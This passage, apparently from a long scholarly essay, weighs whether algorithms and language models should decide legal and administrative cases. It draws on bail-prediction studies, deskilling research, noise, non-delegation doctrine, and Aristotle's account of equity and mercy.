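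Several people who have studied the outright replacement of judges think it is still some way off. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Eat the Law?*, Columbia law professor Tim Wu examines how Twitter and Facebook control hate speech. He concludes that machines won't displace human courts for a long time and that hybrids of people and machines are the predictable future. Eric Posner, whose lecture is the subject of the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, thinks that language models already influence legal decisions but are unlikely to replace judges soon.

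If they are right, the tools that assist people matter more for now. The index of Dubber, Pasquale and Das's *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* (2020) lists technology-assisted review among the topics of Spaulding's chapter. Lawyers use this method to find the relevant documents in a large lawsuit, which may involve millions of them. They read a sample and mark each document as relevant or not. The software learns from their marks and ranks the rest, and the lawyers read from the top down. They still use judgment, but much of it comes at the start, when they know least about the case. A lawyer who read every document herself might notice in the third week that everyone avoids mentioning a certain meeting, and change her mind about what is relevant. Some newer systems help by continuing to learn as the lawyers read, but nobody opens the lowest-ranked documents except for a small sample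 taken as a check.

An official can also keep the job of deciding while doing very little of it. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) describe systems that seem to involve human judgment but do not, and supposedly automated ones that rely on people "behind the curtain". They argue that this mismatch makes it harder for individuals to make decisions about automated systems and for the public to govern them. The official who signs two hundred recommended refusals in a morning only appears to exercise judgment. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this more likely. She may also have less reason to take care. In a study by Shank and colleagues that C4E Journal also summarises, people judged a human decision-maker less harshly for an error when he had worked jointly with an AI system.

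Algorithmic assistance may sometimes leave people with more to judge. In a later paper, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) ask which human work the technology replaces and which it complements. A caseworker who no longer has to guess which claims are fraudulent could spend that time on people like Ruth Hale, whose reasons for refusing her medication had no place on the form. But the economists conclude that better prediction makes some kinds of judgment more valuable and others less. A department that bought the software to save money would probably give the caseworker more claims to process instead.

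### What lawyers find and judges notice

Spaulding's point about what people know also applies to software that doesn't decide cases. COHUBICOL, a European research project on computational law, found very few commercial products that predict judgments, but notes that the legal research service Westlaw has used machine learning to retrieve cases for more than a decade. Suppose Hale's advocate searches for decisions about claimants who refuse treatment. The most helpful one concerns a man who stopped taking a sedative so that he could drive his daughter to dialysis, but the service ranks it ninetieth and the advocate never reads that far. If the tribunal uses the same service, it probably won't find the decision either, and Hale's argument will seem to have no precedent.

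Lawyers also missed cases when they used printed indexes, because some were filed under headings where nobody would look. Software that handles ordinary language may find cases that a keyword search would miss, so it could improve the average search. But an advocate usually can't tell why the software ranked a case ninetieth, which makes the ranking harder to dispute than a heading in a printed index. And when nearly all advocates rely on the same ranking, they all miss the same cases.

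Technology may also affect which people a court notices. Van Grunsven, in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral…*, discusses what she calls moral perception, our often effortless recognition of other people as expressive agents who deserve a response. She observes that we see some people this way less readily than others, and gives the example of how people who are not autistic see autistic people. A hearing gives a judge the chance to see that a defendant's flat voice is not indifference, but the judge might also mistake it for indifference. A system that doesn't use the defendant's voice can't make that particular mistake.

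In "Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice" (2019), the American law professors Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman expect AI to change what people want from courts. They contrast equitable justice, which relies on discretionary moral judgment about the case at hand, with codified justice, which favors standard treatment over discretion. AI suits codified justice because it is efficient and at least appears impartial. As people get used to quick, uniform decisions, they come to expect them, and a human judge who treats two similar defendants differently begins to seem flawed. That makes the next AI system easier to introduce. Re and Solow-Niederman think the effect will be greatest where people have cared most about equitable justice, including criminal cases.

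They also worry that the legal system will become harder to understand, that it will favour whatever data can capture, and that people will feel alienated from it and disillusioned with human judges. An agency might also accept a flawed system because the developer promises to fix it. If the system then proves hard to remove, the developer has little reason to keep the promise.

The drift towards codified justice that Re and Solow-Niederman describe is plausible, but courts have moved that way without AI. The federal sentencing guidelines that took effect in the United States in 1987 set out prison terms in a table of 258 boxes, and judges generally had to keep to the range in the box that applied. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory. This history supports Pamuk's point that calculation was displacing judgment long before today's software, and it shows that a legal system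 can partly reverse the change, in this case after eighteen years. Language models may also weaken the link between AI and codification, because a department could use one either to standardise every decision or to look for unusual circumstances in claimants' letters. Re and Solow-Niederman still give good reasons to expect pressure towards standardising.

### Do people lose the skill?

The change would be harder to reverse if people forgot how to judge. The best-known recent evidence on this is a study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, of four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to spot polyps during colonoscopies. Afterwards the doctors used it for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those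 done without it in the three months after. Each of the nineteen doctors had performed more than two thousand colonoscopies.

Before doctors began using AI software in colonoscopies, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, when they worked without the software, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4 per cent), a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to the software may become less motivated and less focused without it.

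This was an observational study, so other changes could explain some or all of the drop. The two periods involved different patients, and the centres carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the later one, counting those with AI, against 795 in the earlier one. Busier doctors may have missed more. Even with the software, doctors in the later period found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, less than they had found unaided a few months before. Either the loss of skill more than cancelled out the help from the software, or the patients or working conditions had changed. The study can't separate these explanations. It also didn't test whether the doctors would recover after a few weeks without AI, as we might expect if they had lost concentration rather than skill.

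Spotting a polyp is also very different from deciding a benefit claim, because it mostly takes sustained visual attention and a laboratory can confirm what the doctor removed. An older experiment with airline pilots is closer in one respect, because it tested mental tasks as well as manual skill. Casner and colleagues (2014) put sixteen pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off various automatic systems. The pilots' hand flying had held up fairly well even though they seldom practised it, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without the map display. Those who had stayed mentally engaged while the automation was flying did better. This suggests that officials may keep their skill better if they think about each recommendation than if they only sign it.

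New officials, by contrast, might never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library, and gave half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz immediately afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50 per cent and the unassisted group 67 per cent. Because the experiment was randomised, it is stronger evidence of causation than the colonoscopy study, but it was small and measured only what people learned in a single session.

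All this makes it reasonable to worry that officials and judges lose judgment, though it doesn't directly show that they do. The worry is especially reasonable for offices where recruits used to learn by deciding easy cases that software now handles. A decline would also be harder to detect than in a hospital, because no laboratory result shows when a tribunal member has stopped noticing claimants like Hale, and her decisions may look more consistent than before.

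### Non-delegation

Spaulding's remedy shares its name with the non-delegation doctrine in American constitutional law. Article I of the Constitution gives "all legislative powers" to Congress, and courts infer that Congress may not hand them to anyone else. Since Congress can't settle every detail, the Supreme Court held in *J. W. Hampton v. United States* (1928) that Congress may leave decisions to the executive as long as the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide them. Courts have enforced this requirement very weakly. In 1935 the Supreme Court struck down delegations in two cases, one of them under a statute that let the president approve codes of conduct for whole industries. Since then it has accepted instructions as vague as regulating in the "public interest". In *Mistretta v. United States* (1989) it allowed Congress to have a commission write the sentencing guidelines,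 and in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) it rejected another non-delegation challenge by six votes to three.

The non-delegation doctrine's record makes it an unpromising model for anyone who wants firm limits on machines. The larger problem is that the doctrine concerns which institution decides, not whether the decision-maker is human. If Congress wrote a complete points table for disability benefits into a statute, it would have delegated almost nothing, and the department could apply the table by computer without raising any non-delegation problem. Taken literally, the analogy can even favour automation, because an official with wide discretion is much more suspect under the doctrine than a machine applying a fixed formula.

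The objection to delegation is stronger for systems whose workings nobody chose in detail. A legislature that tells a department to buy a neural network and follow its output has left the important choices to a developer and a fitting procedure. American courts have sometimes also considered who receives a power. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court objected to a law that let the larger coal producers set hours and wages for their competitors, partly because they were private parties with interests of their own. A company that designs a risk score and keeps its cut-off secret raises a similar concern, though publication or public ownership would largely address it. Supervision matters too, because a power is a poor candidate for delegation to anyone if the person delegating it can't supervise its use. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, applies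 administrative law to this problem and warns that people may be unable to understand AI systems' decisions or tell whether those systems serve the user's interests.

Spaulding's doctrine probably doesn't depend only on the rule about Congress, since the handbook's index lists due process, the Sixth Amendment (which guarantees a jury in criminal trials), tort law and proxy voting among the topics of his chapter. Jury service is a closer parallel. A juror who finds the evidence confusing may not send her cleverer sister instead, even if the sister would reach a better verdict. Because the duty is personal, the rule excludes even capable substitutes, as the reservation claim must also do. But it excludes the sister, who is also human, because she is not the juror. We would need a further argument to show that a machine may never hold an office in its own right.

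The phrase "conditions of human judgment" suggests one such argument. Judgment takes practice and a working knowledge of cases, and a society that automates every routine decision may lose both before it notices. That is a reason to keep people deciding even where machines do it slightly better today, because someone has to be able to tell when the machines go wrong. The argument depends on evidence of lost skill, which is still thin for officials. It also wouldn't justify reserving every decision for people. A department could keep its staff in practice by having them decide a random tenth of its claims from scratch, and Hale's claim might easily be among those left to the machine.

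## Do people decide better than algorithms?

Psychologists were comparing people with formulas long before courts bought risk scores. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians, who read a file and form an impression, with formulas that give each recorded fact a fixed weight. He found about twenty studies that tested both, and in every one the formula did at least as well. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled the much larger literature on health and behaviour that followed. Formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis. Most of the rest were close to ties. Meehl wrote in a later preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, that no more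 than 5 per cent of 136 studies favoured the clinician.

In a well-known 2018 study, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that laypeople predicted reoffending as accurately as statistical algorithms did. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* and got nearly the same result under similar conditions, but the algorithms were more accurate on three other datasets. The gap was especially wide when participants didn't immediately learn whether each prediction was right. Judges also lack immediate feedback, and may never learn what happened to a defendant they released.

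Meehl himself supplied the standard argument for keeping a person involved. If a formula predicts with 90 per cent confidence that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, a colleague who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the prediction. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include a weight for them, and tuning it on the recorded facts would not help. Ruth Hale is a broken-leg case for the department's points table, which has no entry for her son's seizures. But Meehl also thought that people make such exceptions too often. In 1989 he, Robyn Dawes and David Faust argued that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find so many exceptions that they lose accuracy overall. Presumably most of their reasons are closer to a hunch about the professor's mood than to knowledge of a broken leg.

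### When does an override help?

Suppose an algorithm decides 1,000 cases, each with two options, and gets 200 of them wrong. A judge overrides it in 100 cases. If the algorithm was wrong in 60 of those, she corrects 60 errors and makes 40 new ones, so the total falls to 180. If it was wrong in only 20, she corrects 20 and makes 80, and the total rises to 260. In general, if she overrides n cases and the algorithm was wrong in w of them, the number of errors changes by

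(n − w) − w = n − 2w

Letting a judge override an algorithm reduces errors only if the algorithm is wrong in more than half of the cases the judge overrides.

Improving on the algorithm by overriding it is hard. The algorithm errs in one case in five, so a judge who chose her overrides at random would be wrong four times in five. Even a judge who is good at spotting its mistakes can add errors. If the algorithm errs in 40 per cent of the cases she picks, twice its usual rate, a hundred overrides correct forty errors and introduce sixty, a net increase of twenty. To improve on the algorithm, she has to know something that makes its prediction more likely to be wrong than right, as the broken leg does.

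The threshold moves when the two kinds of error have different costs. Let D again stand for the harm of a needless detention, and H for the harm of a release that ends in re-arrest. Let q be the share of overridden cases in which the algorithm was wrong. When a judge releases people whom the algorithm would have detained, each correction saves D and each new error costs H. The overrides do more good than harm if qD is greater than (1 − q)H, which means

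q > H / (D + H)

If a re-arrest is three times as bad as a needless detention, a judge who releases people the algorithm would have detained must be right more than 75 per cent of the time to improve on it, but when she detains people it would have released, she only needs to be right more than 25 per cent of the time. Two people who agree on every fact about her record could therefore disagree about whether she improved on the algorithm if they weigh the two harms differently.

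### Bail, and the outcomes nobody sees

Researchers have studied bail more closely than most public decisions of this kind. American judges make millions of bail decisions a year, and the law often requires them to predict something fairly definite, such as whether the defendant will miss a court date. Their predictions are hard to check because of what researchers call the selective labels problem. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date or rob a shop, so if a judge detained a man whom the algorithm would have released, we can't see which decision was right. We also can't assume that he would have behaved like released defendants with the same score, because the judge may have had a good reason for detaining him.

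*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, compared an algorithm with New York City judges deciding which defendants to release before trial. The researchers trained the algorithm on several hundred thousand past cases. Some of the judges were much more lenient than others, although they saw broadly similar defendants. The researchers took the people whom the most lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were known, and had the algorithm choose which of them to detain, riskiest first, until it was as strict as a stricter judge. The algorithm chose better than the stricter judges had. In one simulation of a citywide policy, it cut failures to appear in court by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9 per cent without more failures to appear. The judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom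 the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 per cent.

These gains are large but hypothetical, because no New York judge used the algorithm. Extending the result to the whole city also required assumptions about people whom even lenient judges had detained.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who could see an algorithm's score, using 37,855 cases heard by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode the algorithm's recommendation in 18 per cent of cases. They detained about one in eight of the people it recommended releasing, and released more than half of those it recommended detaining. To estimate how detained people would have behaved if released, the researchers used the court's more or less random assignment of judges. If one judge releases almost everybody below a certain score, the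 outcomes of her cases show how risky that group is, and the researchers could extrapolate from judges who came close. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so that no judge was rated worse merely for being more lenient than the algorithm's designers.

On average, the judges' overrides of the algorithm raised the rate of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

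The remaining 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm. In a survey, they reported giving much more importance to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. So some judges can apparently recognise when a fact the algorithm doesn't consider should change its prediction. But the estimates for most individual judges are too imprecise to identify the good ones, so the court couldn't let only those judges override the algorithm.

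The judges generally made up their minds from a written report, before a video hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes and almost never included a prosecutor. The study fairly tests how this city decided bail, but it is weak evidence of what judges can do when they hear a case properly.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, suggests the opposite. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests. In each case, a judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit. In a random half of the cases, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on the defendant's age and nine facts about criminal history, together with a recommendation. The other half show how often judges' decisions matched the recommendation when they hadn't seen it.

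| | Recommendation: release | Recommendation: cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: release | 510 | 195 |
| Judge: cash bail | 89 | 149 |

The selective labels problem affects the bottom row, since nobody knows how those 238 people would have behaved on a signature bond. Random assignment solves part of it. Because the two halves of the trial are alike, the police would have re-arrested about the same number of people in each if the judge had released everyone. We don't know that number, but it cancels out when we compare the halves. If ten fewer released people are re-arrested in the half with scores, the judge must have set bail there for about ten more people who would have been re-arrested if released. The recommendations made no significant difference to the judge's errors, but they reduced the judge's disagreements with the score from about 30 per cent of cases to about 24 per cent.

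Comparing the judge with the score alone is harder, because the score never decided a case by itself. But their error counts can differ only in the 284 cases in the table where they disagree. The judge released 195 of these people against the recommendation, and we know what happened to them next. Suppose a quarter of them were re-arrested, roughly the rate in the whole sample. Then the score would have been wrong about 146 of them and the judge about 49. Even if none of the other 89 would have been re-arrested, the worst case for the judge, the judge's errors would rise to 138, still slightly fewer than the score's.

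Ben-Michael and colleagues do this more carefully and reach a similar result. The score alone would have produced substantially more needless cash bail than the judge did, but the difference in total errors was statistically significant only for some groups, including non-white arrestees. The judge was clearly preferable if a needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is then re-arrested. At lower ratios the data don't show which was better, and the score was not clearly preferable at any ratio the researchers tried. In a 2024 preprint, they also reported that the score did significantly worse in total errors for new violent crime. That isn't surprising, because only 5 per cent of arrestees had a violent re-arrest and the recommendation would still have imposed cash bail on more than a third.

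### Why the bail studies disagree

Much of the conflict comes from what each study held constant. Kleinberg's team and Angelova and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, so they tested who ranks defendants better. In the Dane County trial, the recommendation was cash bail for about 36 per cent of people, and the judge imposed it on about 25 per cent. A stricter decision-maker will usually impose more unnecessary bail even if it ranks people equally well. The formula that converts scores into recommendations already takes local attitudes to risk into account, and the county could change it to make the recommendations more lenient. The trial is therefore good evidence against letting the recommendation decide cases as it stood, but much weaker evidence that a judge predicts better than a score.

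The New York algorithm was also a machine-learning model fitted to local cases, whereas the Wisconsin score is a short points table. This difference may matter less than it seems, because the simple score in the mid-Atlantic city predicted misconduct almost as well as a machine-learning model like New York's. The Wisconsin results are also interim, covering about 40 per cent of the cases in the trial. And cash bail does not always mean jail, because some people pay it and go home.

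*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews this literature and distinguishes whether an algorithm predicts better than judges from what happens when judges receive its advice. It concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. A county could buy an algorithm that predicts better than its judges and see almost no benefit, because the judges decide much as they did before.

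People can also improve outcomes without predicting better than an algorithm. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, found that reoffending fell when parole officers overrode an algorithm to impose stricter supervision. The officers may have known which parolees were dangerous. But closer supervision might make almost any parolee less likely to reoffend, in which case picking parolees at random would have had a similar effect.

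### Noise

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argue that discussions of error concentrate on bias, which is error in one direction, and neglect noise, which is unwanted variation between decisions on similar cases. As one example, they cite *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of American asylum decisions by Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues. It found that one judge in the Miami immigration court granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants and another to 88 per cent. The court assigned cases at random, so differences between the applicants are very unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

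Kahneman and his co-authors use a standard equation from statistics to show why noise matters even when errors in opposite directions seem to balance:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose the right sentence for some offence is 24 months, and half the judges give 18 months while half give 30. The average is right, so the bias is zero, but every defendant gets the wrong sentence and the mean squared error is 36. A formula that gives everyone 28 months has a bias of 4 months and no noise, and its mean squared error is 16. If the formula gave everyone 32 months, the error would be 64. Replacing noisy judges with a uniform rule is an improvement only when the rule isn't too far off, which here means off by less than six months.

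The economist Sendhil Mullainathan notes that the same judge also treats cases differently from day to day. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study that found Louisiana judges gave juveniles longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team lost unexpectedly. It also cites the more famous but less reliable finding that parole decisions vary with the timing of judges' meal breaks. Critics of that finding replied that the order of the cases was not random.

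A harder problem is deciding which cases are alike. Another claimant might have the same spinal condition as Hale and the same answers on the form, but no child to listen for at night. If an official awards the benefit to Hale and refuses it to the other claimant, the decisions look noisy to a researcher who has only the forms. Angelova and colleagues separated useful variation from noise by building a model that predicted judges' decisions from the recorded facts, which in effect removed whatever else had influenced the judges. The best judges did better than the model of their own decisions, so their departures from it must have contained useful information. The weaker judges did worse than their model and would have improved by mechanically following their own usual practice.

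A fixed formula gives the same form the same six points every day, which fits Sunstein's claim in *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022) that algorithms eliminate noise. But language models as people usually run them can answer the same question differently each time, because they choose words partly at random. Users can often reduce this randomness. When Ben-Michael's team tested the language model Llama 3 on the Dane County cases, they set it to always return the same output for the same input. (It was harsher than the judge and would have imposed more needless cash bail, though it had only the facts that went into the score.) But minimizing randomness doesn't always make a model consistent. Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme (2025) repeatedly gave leading models identical legal questions distilled from real cases, with the randomness set to its minimum, and the models sometimes changed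 which party they ruled for.

A department could reduce that kind of noise by running the model twenty times and taking the majority answer, which would be expensive with twenty officials. But the model might still treat claimants differently when they describe the same facts in different words. If a letter with good grammar succeeds and a clumsy one with the same facts fails, the model is noisy in the sense that matters, even if it gives each letter the same answer every time. Arguments can also affect the decision. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) gave identical, randomly generated prompts to twenty model configurations acting as judges, so both the models and the arguments can be compared directly. Departments that bought different models might recreate the asylum lottery between offices.

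Language models' inconsistency is a matter of degree and should be compared with that of the people who decide now. A speaker at an event described in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* concluded that the models fail as substitutes for an ordinary reader because of the "inherently random and arbitrary choices within their design". Yet a model that reversed its own decision in one asylum case in ten, though alarming, would be far more consistent than the two Miami judges.

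### Language models as judges

Consistent decisions are of little use if they are bad, so researchers have begun to test language models on the work of judges. The results depend heavily on what the researchers count as a correct decision.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that other researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. The case had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's decision was either consistent or inconsistent with precedent. GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on how sympathetic the defendant was, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran tried to prompt the model to decide more like the judges but failed.

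The experiment measured which facts changed the decision. It didn't count errors, because it had no answer key. GPT-4o did better than the judges if the correct decision is the one that precedent supports, but worse if a good judge should also give some weight to the person in front of her. According to a *Washington Post* column excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, the judges' greater openness to legally irrelevant factors may be a sign of either fallibility or superior wisdom. A single case can't show which, because a judge moved by sympathy might have noticed something missing from the precedents or might simply have liked the defendant.

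*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for the Polish board that hears appeals about public contracts. On the knowledge test, which had fixed right answers, GPT-4.1 scored up to 88.4 per cent when it could look up legal texts. Human judges marked the written ruling by their own judgment of what was correct, and the best model got 37 marks out of 100. The judges complained of "cardinal errors" in legal logic and procedure.

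GPT-4.1 is now an old model, so the mark of 37 is a poor guide to what current models can do. A more durable finding is that when the researchers had another language model grade the papers, its grades differed substantially from the judges'. Using one model to check another's rulings at scale is much cheaper than paying judges, but it may therefore measure something other than legal quality. We don't know from this, though, how closely a second panel of judges would have agreed with the first.

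A third possible standard is what ordinary people think. Courts often have to decide the ordinary meaning of a word, and the legal scholar Jonathan Choi compared models' answers to such questions, including whether a taco is a sandwich, with those of human respondents. *Generative Gap Filling* reports that three leading models from 2025 differed from the average human answer by 19.7 to 24.1 percentage points, while a typical person differed from it by 21 to 23. The models were therefore about as close to the average answer as a typical person was.

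Even if a person and a model are equally accurate, they affect a legal system differently. Different people miss the average in different directions, so the errors of many judges partly cancel out, which helps an appeal court with several judges. If every court consulted the same model, they would all make the same mistake about tacos. This would replace noise with bias, which could make treatment more equal but the law as a whole worse.

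The choice of standard also affects how well a machine can score. If "correct" means agreeing with people, a model can match people but can never be shown to surpass them, because every disagreement counts as the model's error. If "correct" means following precedent, a model that ignores everything else may easily outscore people. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh would instead test whether a machine's written opinions persuade expert readers as well as a judge's do, though a persuasive opinion can still be wrong.

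### A duty to automate?

If a machine does make fewer mistakes, perhaps an authority needs to justify still using people. Andrew Keane Woods argues in *Robophobia* (2022) that people are biased against machines and hold them to standards they don't apply to one another. Orly Lobel argues in *The Law of AI for Good* that lawmakers concentrate on the harms of automation and neglect its benefits, and that they should compare machines with actual human decision-makers instead of with perfection. These arguments lead naturally to a duty to automate, because a department that knows a machine would wrongly refuse fewer people, but leaves its officials in charge, bears some responsibility for the extra wrongful refusals.

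This argument is serious because keeping human decision-makers can harm people. In the invented figures for Hale's benefit, keeping the officials means that thirty deserving claimants in every thousand go without money. In New York, if Kleinberg's simulation is roughly right, some people are in jail because judges decide instead of an algorithm. The argument doesn't refute the reservation claim, which might rest on something other than accuracy, but anyone who defends the claim has to justify these harms.

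The question also assumes that we can recognise a good decision. This is easier for bail than for most decisions, because researchers can count later events, such as new arrests. But that count depends on whom the police choose to arrest, and the Dane County result depends on how bad we think it is to impose cash bail needlessly. After a disability decision, no later event shows whether the claimant deserved the benefit. Asylum decisions may be even harder to assess, because authorities who wrongly send someone home will often never learn what happened to her. In such cases the department has to choose a standard, and its choice may determine in advance whether the algorithm is judged better than people.

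If nobody can measure how good decisions are, defenders of human decisions can't show that officials decide well. We can sometimes detect failure even without knowing the right answers. If one judge in a court grants 5 per cent of similar claims and another grants 88 per cent, the court is treating many people wrongly, whichever judge is closer to the truth.

But that is an argument for reducing error, and automation is only one way to do it. A court might get some of the same benefit by teaching its weaker judges to ask what the best ones ask, as Angelova and colleagues suggest for defendants' financial resources. It might also have two judges decide each asylum claim. There would be a duty to automate only if the machine also did better than these alternatives, at a cut-off the public accepts and on the people it will be used for.

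Complete automation would also make the algorithm hard to check. The bail studies could estimate the missing outcomes because judges disagreed with one another or with the score, so people whom one judge or the score would have detained were sometimes released. If an algorithm decided every case, everyone above its cut-off would be in jail. If it began to overrate the risk of some group, perhaps because the police had changed where they patrol, the court could not see how the detained members of that group would have behaved if freed, unless it deliberately released some of them against the algorithm's advice.

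## Does a just decision need room for exceptions and mercy?

A decision can follow a rule exactly and still be unjust, because the rule may be wrong for that case. Aristotle gave the classic account of this problem in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, in the fourth century BC. He argued that laws have to use general terms, but human conduct varies too much for any general statement to be right every time, so a sensible legislator chooses wording that suits most cases. When a case falls outside what the legislator foresaw, whoever applies the law should correct it by deciding what the legislator "would have said had he been present". Aristotle called this *epieikeia*, usually translated as equity, and compared it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to fit the shape of a stone.

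Aristotle regarded equity as a kind of justice, so an official who exercises it has to work out what the rule was for rather than do as she likes. The rule in Ruth Hale's case asks about mobility "with treatment", presumably because its drafters didn't want to pay people who could walk well if they took a tablet. If so, they would have made an exception for Hale, who can't safely take her sedating medication. But they may have wanted a cheap test that never required officials to ask about anyone's family, in which case they would have knowingly refused her. Officials often have little evidence of which purpose the drafters had.

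Mercy means giving someone less than the penalty he deserves. Hale isn't asking for mercy, since she claims that the benefit is rightfully hers. Suppose instead that a man hid his wages from the department for a year and deserves six months in prison. By the time a judge sentences him, he has advanced cancer. The law against fraud fits his case, so there is nothing for equity to correct. A judge who suspends the sentence because of his illness shows mercy, while accepting that he deserves prison.

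On the usual view, nobody has a right to mercy, so a machine that sent the man to prison would be harsh but would not wrong him, whereas one that refused Hale would deny her something she was due. The two ideas overlap, though. Aristotle also called a person equitable if he takes less than his share when the law is on his side, which sounds more like mercy. Mercy can also be part of the law. Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, gives the example of sentencing guidelines that treat repentance as a reason for leniency.

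*Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and the Law* (2021) discusses Malcolm Bull's proposal to program mercy into a department's software. Bull thinks that people accept power more readily when the powerful make concessions to the vulnerable. A programmer could easily write a rule that halves the sentence of anyone with a terminal illness, but this would be another general rule, and it would not help a man whose daughter is dying.

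### Individual justice

*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) uses the term "individual justice" for the wider ideal of assessing people on their own qualities and circumstances, not on generalisations about their groups. Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, argues that a predictive model can't do this because it gives the same output to everyone with the same recorded features, based on what happened to earlier people who shared them.

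More features make the groups smaller but don't remove the problem. A form with ten yes-or-no questions can sort claimants into at most 1,024 groups, and one with twenty into about a million. If none of the questions concerns children, Hale will still be in the same group as a claimant who gave the same answers and has nobody to listen for at night. Binns notes that authorities keep a person involved partly because a person can look at information the algorithm ignores. In a later article, *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*, he argues that only human judgment can serve individual justice, though individual justice may conflict with other kinds, such as consistency.

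England's exam results in 2020 show why the ideal appeals to people. The pandemic had stopped pupils from sitting their A-levels, the exams that decide university places. *Information Law and Automated Governance* (Sales, 2023) describes how exam boards generated grades from data that included teachers' rankings of their pupils and the school's past results. A brilliant pupil could come first in her class and still miss a top grade because nobody at her school had recently earned one. She could complain that her grade depended partly on the results of pupils she had never met. After protests, the government abandoned the calculated grades within days.

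Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin defendant, made a similar complaint about his sentencing, which used a risk score based on statistics about other people's reoffending. The state's Supreme Court rejected his challenge in 2016, holding that the score merely gave the judge "more complete information". Many people seem to share his intuition. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018) describes experiments in which some participants thought it unfair in itself for an algorithm to make an important decision from past data.

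Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, add that information is lost when officials turn qualitative facts into numbers. Data tend to record what people did without their reasons. Hale's pharmacy records, for example, would show that she had stopped collecting her prescriptions but not that she did so out of concern for her son, so she would look careless about her health. A points table also gives more influence to whatever is easy to measure, even when something else matters more, so the department decides her claim on distance in metres.

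Solove and Matsumi think that good decisions about people often combine consistency with "swerves for special cases", and that machines struggle when told to be inconsistent. But a justified exception isn't really inconsistent, as Tasioulas argues against Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein. He thinks they wrongly imply that letting officials depart from rules inevitably creates noise. It need not do so if there are good reasons to depart from the rule in some cases and officials reliably recognise them. This is a good answer in principle, but it makes the case for discretion depend on how reliable officials are, and the Miami asylum figures give reason to doubt their reliability.

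### Officials generalise too

In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), the American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer attacked the ideal of individual justice itself, arguing that supposedly individual assessments also rely on generalisations. An official who accepts that Hale's drug would sedate her is relying on what it does to most patients. An official who believes her because her story is detailed and never changes is relying on a view about how honest people usually talk. An official who had learned nothing from earlier cases couldn't decide hers at all.

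If judging people by generalisation is wrong, then officials do wrong as often as models do. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) observes that many people dislike the use of accurate group statistics to judge individuals, but that a coherent objection is surprisingly hard to state.

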